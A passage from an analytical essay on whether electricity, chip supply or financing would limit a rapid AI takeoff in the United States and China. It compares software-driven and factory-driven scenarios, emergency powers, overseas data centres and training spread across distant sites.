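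In the third year the United States needs another 80 GW. The capacity it added in 2025 totaled 53 GW nameplate but should average only about 11 GW of output. Even the 20 GW needed in the first year is three times what was left of that output for data centers.

In theory, spare capacity on the existing grid could cover the first two years. NERC's figures left room for about 96 GW, and the United States would need 60 GW by the end of year two. The 140 GW needed by the end of year three might still fit if data centers also accepted brief power cuts, because the Duke study found room for another 76 GW that way. But the capacity would have to be in the right places, other customers' demand would have to stay flat, and gas plants would have to run far more than they do now. The 300 GW needed in year four exceeds even these two estimates combined. Power would therefore probably bind in year three,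 and almost certainly by year four.

American chip supply would be fairly tight too. If new American chips need about 20 GW in the first year and 80% more each year after that, they would need 121 GW over three years. That is a little less than the 140 GW in the example, so chips and power would run short at about the same time.

China reaches its chip limit much earlier. At Horinger's 2.9 kW per H100-equivalent, using the first year's 5 GW would take 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about as many as Chinese designers would make in 2026 if the others together matched Huawei's output. The second year would take 3.4 million. Three million imported H200s would nearly close the gap. Without them, chips would become the limit in the second year, or in the first if the stockpile of foreign memory runs out.

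Power would become the binding limit in China in about year five or six. By the crude estimate of spare firm capacity, China has room for 90–275 GW of constant load. The total load added since the start of the takeoff passes 90 GW in year five and 275 GW in year six. China's planners seem to think there is less room, so the limit could come a year or two sooner. The 80 GW added in year five alone also exceeds the 67 GW that China's 2025 power plants left for data centers.

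Chinese AI could follow this path only with far more chips than forecasters expect. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, under an optimistic assumption about memory production. At Horinger's power use per H100-equivalent, they would need 35–52 GW, though newer chips should need less. Even at 52 GW, the power plants China adds in one year could supply them all.

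### If software drives the takeoff

A takeoff might not need many new chips at first. AI systems could find better ways to train and run AI, and the improved systems could then do more research on the same chips. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that progress could speed up dramatically by 2030 if AI accelerates AI research, or slow down because of limits on data or energy.

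Software gains can be large. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its models with about 10% as much compute as similarly capable American ones, according to EPRI. Epoch AI cites a test in which identical Nvidia hardware produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second per GPU with one program and 9,228 with another. A company that makes such a switch gets nearly five times the output from the same power. To match that by adding more of the same hardware, a 1 GW site would need almost 4 GW more power.

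Whether these gains would speed up further gains depends on how quickly research gets harder. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), asked whether doubling cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. If it does, and AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, but if it doesn't, each takes longer unless someone adds chips. They leaned toward thinking progress could accelerate, but their data were limited.

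The main objection is that researchers have to test new ideas, and tests use chips. A million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how well research labor can replace compute. They found that labor replaces compute easily in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another that accounts for the growing size of leading experiments. Which version is right matters more for a one-year takeoff than any question about power plants.

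Companies could ease the shortage of compute for experiments by moving existing chips to research. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's compute at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and finds that most of the world's AI compute is probably outside the leading developers. If smuggled chips were a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, China had about 2 million H100-equivalents. The two countries' shares of new chips then imply roughly 14 million in the United States, about eight times OpenAI's total. Their owners use many of them for advertising, video and cloud customers. These chips already have power, and a developer could rent or buy some of them within months.

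This kind of takeoff favors the United States because it has about seven times as many chips. A published or stolen algorithm would give a Chinese company the same gain per chip, but on far fewer chips. Chinese software engineers might also find more savings, since the chip shortage gives them a strong reason to look. New power plants would hardly matter until the better AI created enough demand to fill new data centers.

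### If factories drive the takeoff

In an industrial takeoff, AI and robots speed up physical production by designing and building factories, power plants and more robots. Some of the output goes into building more factories. Growth then depends on how quickly an economy can make all the parts, and China already makes most of them.

In *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, argue that China is the leading manufacturer of nearly everything a data center needs except the chips, and that its grid companies can direct new power to the sites that need it. They expect Chinese chipmakers to catch up eventually, and suggest that China might lead by default if AI becomes a long industrial race without a software-driven takeoff before 2030. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues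 similarly rate China ahead in energy, critical raw materials and connected devices, and the G7 countries and their partners ahead in semiconductors and cloud computing.

China can make far more solar panels than the United States. Its idle factories could make about 800 GW more panels a year, enough for more than 110 desert data centers of 1 GW each. American factories, mostly using imported parts, make enough panels for about seven such sites a year. But the Chinese sites would also need about 2,300 GWh of batteries, and China made only about 1,750 GWh of lithium-ion batteries for all purposes in 2025.

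Labor would be an early limit. More than 5,000 people worked on OpenAI's 1.2 GW site in Abilene, Texas. Dean and Dwarkesh Patel estimate that 100 GW would take about 417,000 workers at that rate. The United States has around 8 million construction workers but only 800,000 electricians. Robots could ease the shortage, and China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics.

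In one scenario of explosive growth, the leading AI company adds a gigawatt every week by 2036, and AI worldwide uses twice as much electricity as the United States now generates, or about 1,000 GW on average. China's 2025 additions should produce an average of 120 GW, and at that pace it could build enough to supply all of this in under nine years. The United States would need about 90 years at its current pace of 11 GW a year.

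This argument is weakest on chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and even a very capable robot would need years to reproduce machines that took the Dutch company ASML decades to develop. Dean and Dwarkesh Patel reply that AI chips lose nearly all their value in three years, so an early lead in chips doesn't last. That seems too strong, since companies were still signing contracts to rent the H100 in 2026, four years after it first shipped. A country that used its early lead to improve its AI would also keep the improved AI after the chips wore out.

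The United States also wouldn't have to compete alone, because South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Germany make memory, turbines, transformers and advanced chips. A ten-year industrial takeoff would test the industrial capacity of the whole group and give these countries time to build factories they now lack.

### More chips for China

China already has enough electricity to run a sudden supply of chips, so better chips or looser export rules could change its position faster than anything else.

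Huawei's main hope for a technical breakthrough is to stack layers of transistors, a method it calls LogicFolding. Stacking could give it the transistor density of a more advanced factory without the best lithography machines. Huawei is starting with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and plans its first stacked AI chip for 2030. Large chips are much harder to stack. Epoch AI estimates that if half of two-layer phone chips worked, only about 1% of two-layer stacks of the largest AI dies would. Nvidia plans to stack its own chips in 2028.

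More smuggling wouldn't close the gap either. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as it could get from Chinese makers in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's figures, in which Nvidia makes about 26 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026.

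A change in export rules could increase China's computing power within months. Three million H200s would more than double it, and the 4 GW they need is a small part of China's surplus power. Some could go into half-empty data centers, although many of those would need better cooling and networking first. The rest would have to wait for new buildings, as they would in the United States. If Washington tightened the rules again during a takeoff, China would keep the chips that had already arrived.

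### Emergency powers and other people's electricity

The US government could act faster in an emergency than it does now. The Defense Production Act lets the president put orders for national defense ahead of a supplier's other orders. The Energy Department can order power plants to run, as it has with coal plants that were due to close. Congress could also suspend environmental reviews or override state decisions for particular sites.

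These powers mostly move supply from one user to another. If AI data centers got all 20 GW of turbines that GE Vernova plans to make each year, they would gain about 17 GW of steady power. That wouldn't cover even the first year of the doubling example, and it would leave nothing for utilities and foreign customers. Training people to cast turbine blades or wind transformers also takes more than a few weeks, even under a presidential order.

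Emergency powers would help more with equipment that already exists. Most data centers have diesel generators for blackouts, but air permits usually limit how many hours they can run. If regulators relaxed those limits, data centers could switch to their generators when the grid is most strained and use the spare capacity that the Duke study found the rest of the time. People living nearby would breathe the exhaust, so the government might face lawsuits even in an emergency.

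Some power is already moving from other users to AI. Three of the five sites in Anthropic's financing deals belong to TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8, companies that started out mining Bitcoin. The sites will have about 830 MW for computing equipment (Epoch AI). A miner's grid connection is often worth more than its old computers, so the miner can profit by switching to AI.

To free up more power than Bitcoin mines use, the government would have to take it from people who don't want to sell. After three doublings, AI would use 160 GW, nearly a third of average American generation in 2025. Closing some aluminum smelters and chemical plants would free up several gigawatts at most, so the rest would have to come from homes, offices and ordinary factories. A government might do that in a war, but it seems very unlikely to do it to give AI companies more compute.

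China cut power to factories in 2021 and 2022 and could do so again. Diverting 5% of its electricity would free up about 60 GW, but China has little reason to do this while it lacks the chips to use that much power.

### Compute in other countries

American companies can also build where power is easier to get. Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data centers* (2026) found that North America's share of the power proposed for new sites above 100 MW fell from 80% in 2025 to 64% in the first half of 2026. The share in Europe, the Middle East and Africa rose from 14% to 21%.

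Most US allies can host only a few gigawatts of AI data centers. The world's total AI capacity at the end of 2025, about 30 GW, equals 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Several allies together could host a useful amount, but they would have to start years ahead and accept higher demand on their grids.

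Gulf states have gas, sun, money and fast approvals. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's site in the United Arab Emirates would have 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 2 million by January 2028, more than all the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The war in Iran has shown the risk of depending on the region. Josh You of Epoch AI wrote in April that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI compute, but could disrupt Gulf investment in it.

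Building data centers abroad eases a shortage of power but not of chips, because those sites draw on the same chip supply. It also gives the host government some control over the compute. In a takeoff, that government might demand access to the best models or keep part of the compute for itself.

### Training across distant sites

A company that can't get 10 GW in one place might get it across a dozen sites. Each site trains a copy of the model on different data. The sites then exchange and combine their updates to the model, so all the copies stay identical.

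Sites need fast connections to exchange updates. If a model has 5 trillion parameters and each update takes 2 bytes per parameter, a site has to send 10 terabytes per update, which takes 8 seconds at 10 terabits a second. If the sites exchange updates once a minute and stop computing while they do, they lose about 13% of their time. They can lose less by compressing the updates, sending them less often or continuing to compute during the transfer.

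Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, and EPRI reports that companies have synchronized sites 15–50 miles apart. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (October 2025), Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of Epoch AI worked out how a 10 GW training run could use about a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometers. They still expected companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first, presumably because one big site is simpler to run.

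Training across many sites would help the United States more than China. American spare capacity is scattered across many local grids, and an 800 MW site is much easier to connect than a 10 GW one. Much AI work doesn't need coordination between sites, because companies split their AI compute about equally among training, experiments and serving users. China could try to join up its many small data centers, but with mismatched chips, the fastest would have to wait for the slowest. Spreading training across sites doesn't add electricity, so it would matter most in the second and third years of the doubling example, when the American grid has enough spare capacity in total but not in any one place.

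### The cases for power, chips and finance

The best argument that power will be the deciding factor is that electricity is hard to transport or stockpile. A company can fly chips to another continent and borrow money anywhere, but it can't import 80 GW of power. The grid's spare capacity can also be used only once. Dean and Dwarkesh Patel calculate that, if AI grows quickly, the 76 GW from flexible demand would last only from 2026 to 2028. Fortune (2025) reported a warning from Goldman Sachs that the grid could severely limit the industry's growth. The argument is convincing for the United States in a three-year takeoff. It is weaker over one year, when most of the chips that matter already have power, and over ten, when companies can build new plants.

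Chips are even more likely to be the limit in a short takeoff, since new chip factories take longer to build than most power plants and only a few companies can make the key parts. Money doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Nvidia's 2025 earnings alone could have paid for three years of TSMC's investment, according to Dean and Dwarkesh Patel. TSMC could also switch some production from phones to AI, because Nvidia used only about a fifth of its capacity. There is less room to do the same with memory, since Nvidia already uses 52% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2026 in Epoch AI's model. For China, chips are the limit in a takeoff of one or three years under almost any assumption, unless the United States sells it far more of them.

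Finance matters most if AI's abilities grow faster than its revenue. At $50 billion per gigawatt, the 80 GW in year three would cost $4 trillion, about 13% of US GDP. Spending on AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in early 2026. The Information estimates a cost of about $7 trillion by 2030, based on a forecast of 156 GW for data centers worldwide. Investment by the five largest American cloud companies was already on course to exceed what their operations brought in, starting in the third quarter of 2026.

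But lenders have moved quickly so far. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone designed the financing for Anthropic's chips as the first deal in a program for more than 20 GW by 2028. In a takeoff, AI could do work that companies now pay trillions of dollars in wages for, so investors would have good reason to fund more compute. They would be more likely to hold back just before a takeoff, when nobody could yet be sure it was coming and there was still time to order the turbines and transformers.
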